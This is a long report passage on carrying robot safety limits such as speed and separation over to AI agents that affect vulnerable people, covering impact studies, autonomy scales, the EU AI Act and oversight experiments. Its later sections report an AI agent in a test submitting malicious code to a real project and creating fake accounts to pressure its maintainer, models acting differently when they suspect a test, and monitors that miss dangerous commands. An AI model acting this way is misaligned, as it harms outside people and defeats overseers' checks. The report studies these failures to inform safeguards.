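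### Simulated limits and the case for slowing down near children

Paez-Granados and Billard used their head-impact measurements to build a simulation covering other speeds, weights and materials. For children aged 3 to 12, the risk of a skull fracture reached 5% at a relative speed of 1.41 m/s. Relative speed includes the child's own movement. If a small child walks toward the robot at 1.1 m/s, the robot only has to approach at about 0.3 m/s for them to collide at that speed. A child running at 1.5 m/s would exceed it even if the robot were stationary.

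For children under 18 kg, the simulation predicted concussion from a blow to the head at only 0.15 m/s. This figure is less certain because the slowest real test was at 1.0 m/s, where the model was least accurate and overestimated the head-injury score by 32%. The crash tests cannot confirm or refute the prediction, since the dummy could not register internal head injuries.

Above 20 kg, the robot's weight made almost no difference to a blow to the child's head, so making it lighter helped little unless it became very light. This is because the collision formula uses the reduced mass, which, with the dummy's 2.7 kg head, is 2.4 kg for a 20 kg robot and only 2.6 kg for a 133 kg one. A soft cover helped more. In the simulation, rubber reduced the head's peak acceleration by up to 82% compared with hard plastic, although the researchers had physically tested only one material.

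Paez-Granados and Billard concluded that limiting speed around vulnerable people was the most effective measure, followed by the choice of material. They want regulators to set these speed limits and to require automated vehicles of this kind to recognise vulnerable people, for example by classifying individuals by age or gender within privacy rules. Their proposal resembles an autonomy limit that depends on who is affected, but it reduces only speed and concerns only physical collisions.

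The evidence for the exact numbers is limited. One child dummy cannot represent a toddler, a ten-year-old or a child with brittle bones. The researchers tested most combinations of speed, weight and body part only once. They estimated children's injury probabilities by scaling down adult data, because there are too few records of injured children to calculate them directly. The chest estimate covers broken ribs but not damage to the organs behind them, which can occur without a fracture. The adult dummy does not represent older people. The researchers cite data suggesting that the risk of a broken shin is 1.68 times as high for men over 70 and 1.89 times as high for women over 70. The tests are therefore good evidence that a collision that usually only bruises or breaks an average man's shin can seriously injure a small child at the same speed, but they are weaker evidence for any particular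 speed limit.

A more recent collision test shows that a speed limit also has to cover every way of operating the machine. Memmesheimer and colleagues drove a litter-collecting robot into devices that measure impact force and imitate the give of human tissue. The robot's target speed in autonomous mode was 0.3 m/s. When a person steered it remotely, it went faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force. Removing the robot's autonomy made it more dangerous because the lower speed applied only in autonomous mode.

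### Whether robots detect people reliably

A robot can slow down for a child only if it detects the child in time. Ordinary safety scanners detect objects without identifying them, so several research groups are trying cameras and deep learning, in which software learns to recognise people from labelled images. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* compares four such methods on a robot arm that tightens screws while a person works nearby. The researchers measured the longest delay before the robot slowed to a safe speed, and compared the software's estimates of the person's position with motion-capture readings.

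| What the software looks for | Longest delay | Distance a person walks in that time | Error in measured distance from the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box around the whole body | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 0.40 m |
| The outline of the whole body | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 0.33 m |
| The position of each joint | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m |
| The outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m |

The most accurate method was also the slowest. It reduced the position error by 6 cm compared with the method that locates joints, but its extra delay gave the person time to walk another 81 cm. The robot still finished the job in about 22.8 seconds with either method, compared with 27.0 seconds with a conventional laser scanner. It took 24.8 and 25.6 seconds with the two whole-body methods. The researchers attribute the longer time with the scanner to its large allowance for how far a body part can reach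 into its field before being detected.

The failures of the four methods matter more for safety than the time saved. The method that draws a box around the body missed the person entirely in certain poses. The joint-based method struggled when something partly hid the body, and both methods that locate body parts had trouble detecting the outstretched arms of someone sitting far from the camera. At six metres, the error for some body parts exceeded half a metre. The researchers tested one person on one task. They describe their work as a feasibility study and say the system should not be treated as certified safety equipment. A system that misses a seated adult's arm might well miss a crouching child, but the experiment did not test this.

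Memmesheimer and colleagues came closer to that case. Over three years, they and a panel of experts evaluated three robots in Germany: a book adviser in a library, a sweeper in a pedestrian underpass and the litter collector in a park. They found that standard test objects imitate adult legs but not children or walking aids, so they made their own for the park robot. Two cloth-covered shapes represented a five-year-old standing and squatting. A pole represented a hiking stick that could trip its owner if the robot knocked it, and a thin chrome pipe represented the leg of a charcoal grill.

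The robot's depth camera detected the objects in most cases, including the standing child, but missed the grill leg. Detecting people alone would not prevent every injury, because a robot that knocks over a grill can scatter hot coals over people it never touches. Only the bumper, not the camera, was part of the certified safety system, and a bumper reacts after contact has begun. For a small child, the robot's low speed and gentle impact were therefore more dependable protection than its camera.

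The underpass robot carried a certified laser scanner and stopped in time for the test objects, including a standard black cylinder. It also detected the edge of a staircase. The library robot stood still throughout, so there was little to test. The panel ended its safety tests after the controlled trials and did not repeat them when the robots worked among the public. Its reason was that the machines had not changed, but their surroundings had. The paper gives no detection rates, so it shows that particular failures occur but not how often a robot would fail to detect a child.

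Paez-Granados and Billard's proposal requires a robot to tell children from adults, but neither detection study measured whether a robot could do this. A robot that stops for everyone only needs to detect that somebody is there. A robot that uses a lower speed only around children must also classify the person correctly, and mistaking a child for a short adult would count as failing to detect a child. A robot that cannot reliably tell them apart should use the child's limit wherever children may be present, just as a robot that cannot tell which body part it might hit has to use the limit for the face.

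General-purpose AI models may eventually make such distinctions more easily. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a demonstration in which one of the company's robotics models watches a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk of a shock and estimates the last moment at which someone could step in. The company says that its models can also detect people entering a robot's work area and are designed to stop, but that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A safety rating would require evidence of how often the model fails to recognise a danger and how long it takes to respond, which one video cannot provide. Until such evidence exists, a robot that runs on one of these models needs a separate, certified device to stop it.

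## Turning the robot rules into limits on software

The robot rules start with a distance in metres. An AI agent has no physical position in that sense, since it can change a record on another continent in milliseconds. Adapting the rules to software therefore requires another way to measure how close an action is to hurting someone.

### What could replace metres

The simplest substitute is the number of steps between an action and a person. An agent that sets the rate of a patient's infusion pump is one step away, while one that edits the hospital's list of suppliers is many steps away. But software can run through several steps in under a second and carry an error through all of them, so extra steps protect people only if someone or something checks the result along the way. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a system for banks that blocks every agent whose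 input depends on an agent that has failed a test, however long the chain between them. In its simulation of 17 agents, the failure of a trading agent adds 15 points to the risk score of an agent one step away and 25 points to that of an agent three steps away, which also depends on the blocked agents in between.

The time before harm is more useful, because designers can compare it directly with the stopping time. If an agent overwrites a prescription at noon and a nurse gives the next dose at six, people have six hours to find the mistake, but they may have only seconds if the agent controls the pump that delivers the drug.

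Those six hours help only if someone can still undo the change. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that reversibility is a property of the action and does not depend on who approved it. A doctor's approval settles who is responsible for deleting a file, but it does not bring the file back. It can be hard to decide whether an action is reversible, though. In one of their examples, an agent sorts a public office's incoming documents and emails each one to the right department. They classify the emails as reversible and treat the human recipients as a natural safeguard against errors. That is reasonable for a receipt, but if the agent sends a child's medical file to the wrong person, returning the file does not undo the disclosure.

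The harm an action does also depends on how many people it reaches and how vulnerable they are. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the movement is the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

In a factory, the distance between a robot and a person and the speed at which they approach each other determine the time to contact, and any contact is with a human body. A software designer has to find out separately how soon an action causes harm, whether anyone can undo it, and whom it affects.

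### Published ways to grade an agent

Several researchers have already proposed scales or scores for limiting agents. The best known comes from Feng and colleagues, who define five levels of autonomy by what the user does:

- Level 1: the user is an operator, who makes the plan and calls on the agent for help.
- Level 2: the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work.
- Level 3: the user is a consultant, who gives advice while the agent leads.
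- Level 4: the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- Level 5: the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with given tools in a given environment. A certificate could allow level 5 on a test copy of a hospital's records but only level 2 on the live records, although they do not propose this. But the levels describe only the user's role, and a technician who approves every step can still approve one that harms a patient.

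Safin and Balta add a second scale for what the agent can reach, which they call agency. A level 1 agent works only with text that someone gives it. Level 2 adds safe local tools, and level 3 adds read-only access to outside sources. A level 4 agent can make changes that are easy to undo, and a level 5 agent can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments or final entries in an official record. They argue that agents with more autonomy should have less agency, because people have fewer chances to correct them. The scale fits databases better than conversations, because a chatbot that only talks would be at the lowest level even if it were talking to a distressed child.

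Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, comes closest to a distance for software. The theory treats an organisation as a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and individual resources such as files. The "blast radius" between two actions depends on how far up the tree one has to go to find a unit that contains both resources:

$$d = \frac{F}{2^{2D+1}}$$

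Here $D$ is the depth of that shared unit (0 for the whole company, 1 for a division), and $F$ runs from 1 for ordinary data to 2 for the most sensitive. Each agent has a budget, and no two actions within its reach may be further apart than that budget. In Parisel's example, the budget is 0.5. An agent that writes audit evidence in one division and reads legal files in another has a blast radius of 1.75 / 2 = 0.875, which exceeds the budget. If the two resources were in different departments of the same division, the blast radius would be 1.75 / 8 = 0.22, which is within it.

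This limits how widely one agent's powers spread, but it takes little account of injury. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, so reading a patient's record and deleting it count as equally close. Parisel acknowledges that the blast radius does not measure severity. Sensitivity can at most double the blast radius, whereas moving the shared unit one level up the tree multiplies it by four. An agent with access to the most sensitive patient data in one department can therefore have a smaller blast radius than an agent that handles cafeteria menus in two departments.

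Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj instead give each agent a risk score:

$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,W$$

$I$ is the impact of an error, from 1 to 10, $A$ is autonomy, from 1 to 5, and $W$ is a score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool that makes irreversible changes adds 5 points to $W$, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that only reads internal data adds 0.5. The simulated trading agent has the maximum impact and autonomy and a tool score of 13, so it scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2 out of 38.

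Requiring human approval lowers the score a great deal. If a person had to approve each of the trading agent's actions, its autonomy would fall from 5 to 1 and its score to 11.2. That would move it from the highest of the three risk tiers to the lowest, although it could still make the same trades. Such a large reduction makes sense only if the person would notice a bad trade.

| Proposal | What it grades | What it considers about the people affected |
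|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | How much the user takes part | Nothing directly |
| Safin and Balta | The user's part, the agent's reach and reversibility | Nothing directly, though data protection and other laws constrain the design |
| Parisel | How far apart an agent's powers are within an organisation | How sensitive the data are |
| Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj | Impact, autonomy and tools | Financial or operational harm, but not who suffers it |

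None of the four tightens a limit because the affected person is a child or a patient. A hospital could account for this in the risk score by assigning a higher impact to errors that affect patients. In the original proposal, the head of the business line that owns the agent sets the impact and a risk officer countersigns it, so nobody who represents the affected people has a say.

### A speed rule for software

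Engineers calculate a robot's safe gap from how far the robot and the person move before the robot stops. The equivalent for software is how much harm an agent does before someone or something stops it. The rule below is this report's own reconstruction and does not come from any standard:

$$r \times T \times h \le H$$

Here $r$ is the number of actions per second, $T$ is the stopping time in seconds, $h$ is the harm each action does, and $H$ is the harm limit. The product on the left is the harm that builds up between the first harmful action and the stop.

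Suppose an agent starts corrupting records in a hospital's live system at 2 writes a second. A monitor takes 20 seconds to notice, a technician takes 10 seconds to decide what to do, and the shutdown takes 5 seconds. In those 35 seconds the agent makes 70 writes. If each write damages one record and the hospital will tolerate at most 10 damaged records, the agent may make only one write every 3.5 seconds. Alternatively, the agent could keep its speed if the hospital cut the total time from 35 seconds to 5.

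The stopping time has to be the longest plausible one, as it does for robots. If nobody watches the agent at night and the technician arrives eight hours later, the same limit allows one write every 48 minutes. Keeping the agent off the live system until morning would then make more sense.

A short hold before each write takes effect can restore much of the agent's speed. If a stop cancels the writes that are still waiting, a hold of $d$ seconds shortens the harmful period from $T$ to $T - d$. With a 30-second hold and a 35-second stopping time, only 5 seconds' worth of writes reach the records, so the agent could keep working at 2 writes a second and damage no more than 10 records. The hold is the closest software counterpart to the protective separation distance because it separates the action from the person in time. It helps only if the monitor inspects writes while they wait. If people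 notice the problem only once records go missing, the hold delays its discovery by the same amount of time as the damage.

A designer can account for vulnerability by raising $h$, because the same error does more harm to a sick person, or by lowering $H$, because the hospital will tolerate less harm to its patients. Doing both for the same reason would count the vulnerability twice. For some records, such as current drug doses, the harm limit may be zero, so the agent can't change them at any speed unless a person checks each change first.

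### When no speed is safe

The multiplication underestimates damage at low speeds. For an agent that makes one write an hour, it gives about 0.01 writes in 35 seconds, but the first harmful write has already happened by the time anyone starts to respond. If that write deletes 1,000 records, the damage is at least 1,000 records, however slowly the agent works. The example robot had a similar minimum, needing a gap of 0.31 m even when it was barely moving.

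The rule therefore needs a second condition, that no single action may do more harm than the limit: $h \le H$. With a limit of 10 damaged records, the two conditions together give these results:

| Records one write can damage | Shortest safe interval if stopping takes 35 s | Shortest safe interval if stopping takes 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 5 | 17.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 10 | 35 s | 5 s |
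| More than 10 | None | None |

A cap on each action is the software counterpart of power and force limiting in robots, because it still protects people when monitoring fails to detect anything. The cap can be a narrow set of permissions, a maximum dose or a spending limit. It has to limit the effect of an action, not the number of commands, since one command can delete an entire database, as in the nine-second deletion described under "Incident reports from live computer systems".

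Safin and Balta describe two ways to build such a cap. "Tool fencing" restricts what a tool will accept, so a database tool could reject any request that would change more than one patient's record. "Write staging" puts changes into a draft first, and the official record doesn't change until a person or program confirms the draft. Even a very large mistake is harmless if the check before confirmation catches it. However, not every system supports drafts, and adding a separate staging layer slows the work down.

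A cap on the size of each action isn't enough on its own either. An agent that may not spend more than 100 euros at a time can still make 50 purchases of 99 euros. Robot designers can often choose between limiting speed and limiting force, but an agent that acts repeatedly on a live system generally needs limits on both how often it acts and how much each action can do.

### From identifying people to resuming work

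Before the agent in the earlier example removes duplicate entries from a hospital's patient records, the hospital has to identify who may be affected. Its staff can do much of this without relying on the AI model's guesses, because they know which database is live and which records belong to children or current patients. They can attach this information to the data as labels that the agent cannot change.

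The hospital then chooses a limit for each group. It might let the agent work freely on a test copy and allow up to 10 unchecked errors in the records of people who have not visited for years. For current patients, it might require a person to confirm every merge.

When a label is missing or doubtful, the stricter limit should apply, because overlooking a patient usually does more harm than slowing the agent down unnecessarily. If it does 20 times as much harm, the stricter limit is the better choice whenever the chance that a patient is affected exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A strict default also gives hospitals a reason to label carefully, since under a looser one a hospital could speed up its agent by keeping poor records of whom the agent affects.

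Something other than the AI model has to enforce the limit. Barez argues that robots need safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter. For software, Safin and Balta put the restriction in the tool's own code, which rejects a forbidden request whatever the reason for it. They also distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always pauses for help at a fixed step, from an escalation, where it pauses if it judges that it cannot safely go on. An escalation relies on the agent's own judgement, which the limit is supposed to protect people from, so actions affecting current patients call for a checkpoint.

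The restriction must cover indirect routes too. Parisel notes that an agent without access to sensitive data may still approve another agent's access, or write something that another agent reads and acts on. The theory assumes that any two agents that can communicate directly can influence each other, because even a reply to a delegated task can carry instructions. In the hospital, a restricted agent must not be able to pass its forbidden merges to an unrestricted one.

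Once the limit is in force, the hospital needs a way to stop the agent. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest two stages, based on how far the agent's written reasoning has drifted from an approved baseline. If the drift is moderately above the alarm threshold, a person reviews the agent while it keeps running. If the drift is more than 1.5 times the threshold, or the review is still open after a set number of days, the system takes the agent offline and blocks the agents that depend on it. Reviewing the agent first avoids needless shutdowns, but the days of review count as stopping time under the speed rule, and an agent that makes 2 writes a second makes 172,800 in a day. When patients may be affected, the first alarm should therefore tighten the limit immediately, even if the agent keeps working.

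Restarting a stopped agent also needs rules. In the system Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose, an agent returns only after passing its full set of tests again, and it must also be suspended and retested when the underlying model gets a new version. Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment change. The hospital would also have to repair the damaged records and keep count of the harm already done. If each restart reset the count to zero, an agent with a limit of 10 damaged records could damage 50 by the fifth time staff stopped it.

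### Objections to the approach

It is unclear what $H$ should measure, because a wrong dose, a leaked diagnosis and a cruel message to a child have no common unit and cannot be added up. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on legal liability for agents, notes that immaterial harms such as violations of rights are hard to identify and prove. Robot engineers have a smaller version of this problem, which they handle by setting separate limits for force and pressure and for each part of the body. Software designers could likewise set one limit for wrong doses and another for disclosed records, and stop the agent when it reaches either.

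This works for harms that people can count, but it does not work well when a child gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot, because there may be no single harmful message to count. A designer could still limit the length or topics of conversations, but the speed rule would not help choose those limits.

Affected people may also be absent, with nothing in the data to identify them. An agent that changes widely used software may affect hospitals that its developers have never heard of. A cap on each action still helps here, because it doesn't depend on detecting anyone. Beyond that, the developers have to assume that some of the people affected are vulnerable. The same strict limit then applies to everyone, and the approach loses its main attraction, which is letting the agent work faster when nobody vulnerable is involved. The approach therefore suits hospitals and schools, which know whom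 they serve, better than software that anyone may use.

Small harms to many people can add up without any one of them reaching a limit. An agent that overcharges a million customers by one euro each takes a million euros, yet no customer loses enough to trigger an alarm. Likewise, 1,000 copies of an agent that are each allowed to damage 10 records can together damage 10,000. An operator can set two limits, one for each person and one for the total across all copies, but the second works only if someone measures the total. Interface notes that some harms become visible only over time or at scale, and the stopping time has no upper limit until somebody notices them.

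A more serious objection is that restrictions can deny help to the people they are meant to protect. Suppose the hospital's agent has to add 10,000 urgent allergy warnings to patients' records. At 2 writes a second it finishes in about 1.4 hours, but at one write every 3.5 seconds it takes 9.7 hours, and some patients may receive the wrong drug in the meantime. A chatbot that ends the conversation when a teenager mentions self-harm may do similar damage.

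The best reply is to restrict particular actions rather than all contact with particular people. The agent could add warnings quickly but delete them only after approval, because an unnecessary warning is usually less dangerous than a missing one. A chatbot could refuse to discuss methods of self-harm but keep talking to the teenager and help them reach a person. This reply weakens the argument for choosing the stricter limit whenever there is doubt, which assumes that a needless restriction does little harm. When delay can injure someone, the hospital has to weigh that danger against the danger of letting the agent act.

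Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, studied the hazards of a two-armed robot that helps people put on a jacket or a surgical gown. Safety rules often recommend an emergency stop to avoid a collision, but the researchers warn that such a stop could harm someone whom the robot is dressing or helping to keep their balance. They found no standard that gives guidance for tasks in which physical contact is the purpose. Their warning comes from an analysis of possible hazards, not from recorded injuries, but it also applies to software. An agent that stops halfway through merging two patient records may leave the allergies in one and the prescriptions in the other.

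Designers can deal with this by deciding in advance how the system can stop safely at each point in a task. A dressing robot might loosen its grip and support the person's arm. A database can group related changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The time the system takes to reach a safe state has to count towards the stopping time, which lowers the permitted speed further. Some tasks, such as keeping a patient's breathing support running, may have no safe stop. Before the agent starts such a task, a person or a simpler backup system has to be ready to take over.

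### What the EU AI Act requires

Three provisions of the European Union's AI Act bear on this approach, but only one applies so far. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where this causes or risks significant harm, according to a summary by Modulos. The ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour, so it would not normally cover an agent that accidentally deletes a patient's record. Article 5 is also an outright ban with no graduated limits. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *Chapter II*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

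Articles 9 and 14 apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires their providers to manage risks throughout the system's life. Under paragraph 9, they must consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups", according to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. The wording covers anyone the system affects, not only its users. It requires providers to consider these people but does not prescribe a lower speed or less autonomy for their sake.

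Other parts of Article 9 come closer to the method above. Providers must first reduce risks through the system's design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain. They must also give the organisations that use the system the information they need, and test the system against measures and probability thresholds they have defined beforehand. A harm limit could be one of those thresholds, although the Act leaves the choice to the provider.

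Article 14(3) is the closest the Act comes to limiting autonomy. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both. A hospital ward full of patients is a different context of use from a test copy, so stricter oversight on the ward would fit the wording. However, the paragraph does not mention vulnerable people, and oversight concerns only the agent's independence, not its speed or the size of its actions.

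Providers were due to meet the high-risk rules from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include certain uses in education, employment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

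The same regulation exempted AI in machinery from most of the Act's high-risk rules and left it to the EU's separate machinery law, so Articles 9 and 14 will mostly not apply to factory robots. The two articles will also not apply to many general-purpose coding agents, even those changing a hospital's database, unless their intended purpose is one that the Act lists as high-risk.

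## Experiments on human approval, automated checks and AI restraint

A person can apply an autonomy limit by approving each action, a separate program can check each action, or the AI system itself can hold back when it recognises a danger. Many designs rely on a person. For example, the risk score by Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj drops sharply when someone must approve every action. However, in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, people missed about six out of seven dangerous commands.

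### Dangerous commands that people approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve commands or, in auto mode, leave the decision to an automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study comparing the two, for which the company hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew that they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

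The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The table, calculated from counts that Anthropic published, shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Program blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Program allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding human review would hardly have helped. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the program let through, which would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had been equally likely to refuse every command, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Six refusals are limited evidence, but they suggest that the commands the program missed were also hard for people to recognise.

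The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the program's refusal rate stayed the same. Habit is only part of the problem, because even at the start the testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands. Asking people less often would therefore not be enough to make them reliable.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most of its subscription plans. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, so they may have checked less carefully than a database administrator who would have to repair the damage. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

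The 89% figure covers only clearly dangerous commands. It doesn't measure how often the program blocks harmless ones, so a program that blocked everything would score 100%. Many harmful actions look ordinary, such as merging the records of two patients who share a name. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, university researchers found that an earlier version of the check missed 81% of the actions that went further than they should have. Apollo Research, a British safety company working with Anthropic, tested the check on synthetic attacks. The share missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check, although Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate for ordinary use.

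People may oversee an agent better when they judge a whole plan instead of one command. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the agent's plans. Rejecting a plan suggests that the user read it, but not necessarily that they spotted a danger, since they may have wanted something else. A hospital whose agent merges duplicate records might therefore do better to have staff review the full list of proposed merges once than to ask them about each merge separately.

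### Serious harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic also studied real work from May and June 2026, drawing on sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database counts as 7 on the ten-point severity scale.

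Of the sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level the company examined.

This result is closer to real life than the experiment, but it is weaker evidence about cause. Nobody randomly assigned users to a mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would make the harmful share there look smaller even if auto mode prevented nothing. Because every session in the comparison had already raised suspicion, neither percentage shows how often ordinary use causes serious harm. The comparison also concerns people who had kept manual approval on, which many users don't.

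Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who checks one important change to a system they know well is in a different position from a tester answering a long run of requests about a stranger's code. But the experiment didn't test that kind of review, so the advice relies on a plausible assumption about careful reviewers rather than a measured catch rate.

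### An AI agent that targeted a real person

One reviewer of this kind stopped an AI agent in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well seven AI models could solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

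In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among the 43 runs with the company's model Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

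The institute ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert, which came on the morning of 28 July, but the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July. Under the speed rule, stopping time is counted from the start of the harmful activity, so it was about three days, nearly all of which passed before the alert. The institute's monitoring had not been built to watch the exercise as it ran.

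The exercise itself partly explains why agents overstepped. In some runs, a faulty task description made the task look impossible within the permitted scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had explicitly told them to leave outsiders alone, because the institute had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well.

### Telling the agent that its target was real

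During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might have stopped if it had known they were real. In October, the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which introduced a study of this possibility. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe replaying the scenario with simulated websites and tools, so that nothing the model did could reach a real person.

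On a long task, Mythos 5 works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers restarted the model from such a summary at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. They first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that the attack would have consequences for real people. They ran the scenario 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns each time. They counted a run as a continued attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

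The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued in every run. When the researchers asked it separately, though, the model usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person if it had been given about four or more clarifications.

An outright ban worked much better than the facts alone. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, on top of the 16 clarifications, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. This remaining risk is another reason for a hospital to have software outside the model act on the labels in patients' records.

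Mythos 5 also became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated as the attack progressed. New evidence does not explain this change. The researchers had another AI model assess what Mythos 5 had seen along the way, and it found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one. Anthropic's testers also did worse as their sessions went on, although probably for different reasons. In both cases, a check that works in the first minutes may not work hours later.

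Other models had similar problems. Across the ten models in Järviniemi and colleagues' main replay, 42% of runs ended in a continued attack. When a model did stop, it typically did not undo its earlier actions against the maintainer. People may therefore still have to find and reverse what an agent did before it stopped.

### Restraint in newer models

The researchers also built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and ran eight models on them to see how common such attacks are. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and read the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped short in other cases. The GPT models are from OpenAI and the rest are from Anthropic.

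| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

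Of the two models at 0%, Opus 5.5 is more reassuring because it mostly stopped on the grounds that the attack was out of bounds, which is what an operator would want. GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because the attack looked impractical, so it might go ahead where the attack is easier.

The newest Anthropic models' low attack rates may still overstate their restraint. These models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, and this suspicion generally led models not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate better behaviour from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's rate may instead understate its restraint. In 89% of its runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might act differently when it believes the consequences are real.

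All these results come from simulated cybersecurity tasks with some safeguards switched off, so the rates do not carry over to a hospital or a school. The clarifications appeared in the model's summary of its own work, whereas an operator would normally put such information in the instructions. In the replay, knowing about a real person was not enough to restrain one capable model in the middle of a hard task. That person, the maintainer, was an uninvolved adult rather than a child or a patient, so the replay did not test whether the model would treat a vulnerable person differently.

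A separate program can also fail. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident at the company.

### Users who disclose that they are vulnerable

In conversations, the vulnerable person is often the user, and models tend to respond more safely when told this. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 questions from an online forum about eating disorders to three models that anyone can download (Gemma, GLM and Qwen). They asked each question once on its own and 16 more times with a short invented biography of the user. The biographies varied in gender, race and body size, and 70% also indicated an eating disorder. Another AI model graded the answers on seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behaviour, and the researchers converted the grades into a score out of 100.

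Disclosing an eating disorder raised the average score by 10 to 14 points. High-risk answers were about twice as common when the model saw only the question, even though the wording often hinted at the person's condition. In one paraphrased example, a user asks how to lose 20 pounds in a month and mentions already being close to their "UGW" (goal weight).

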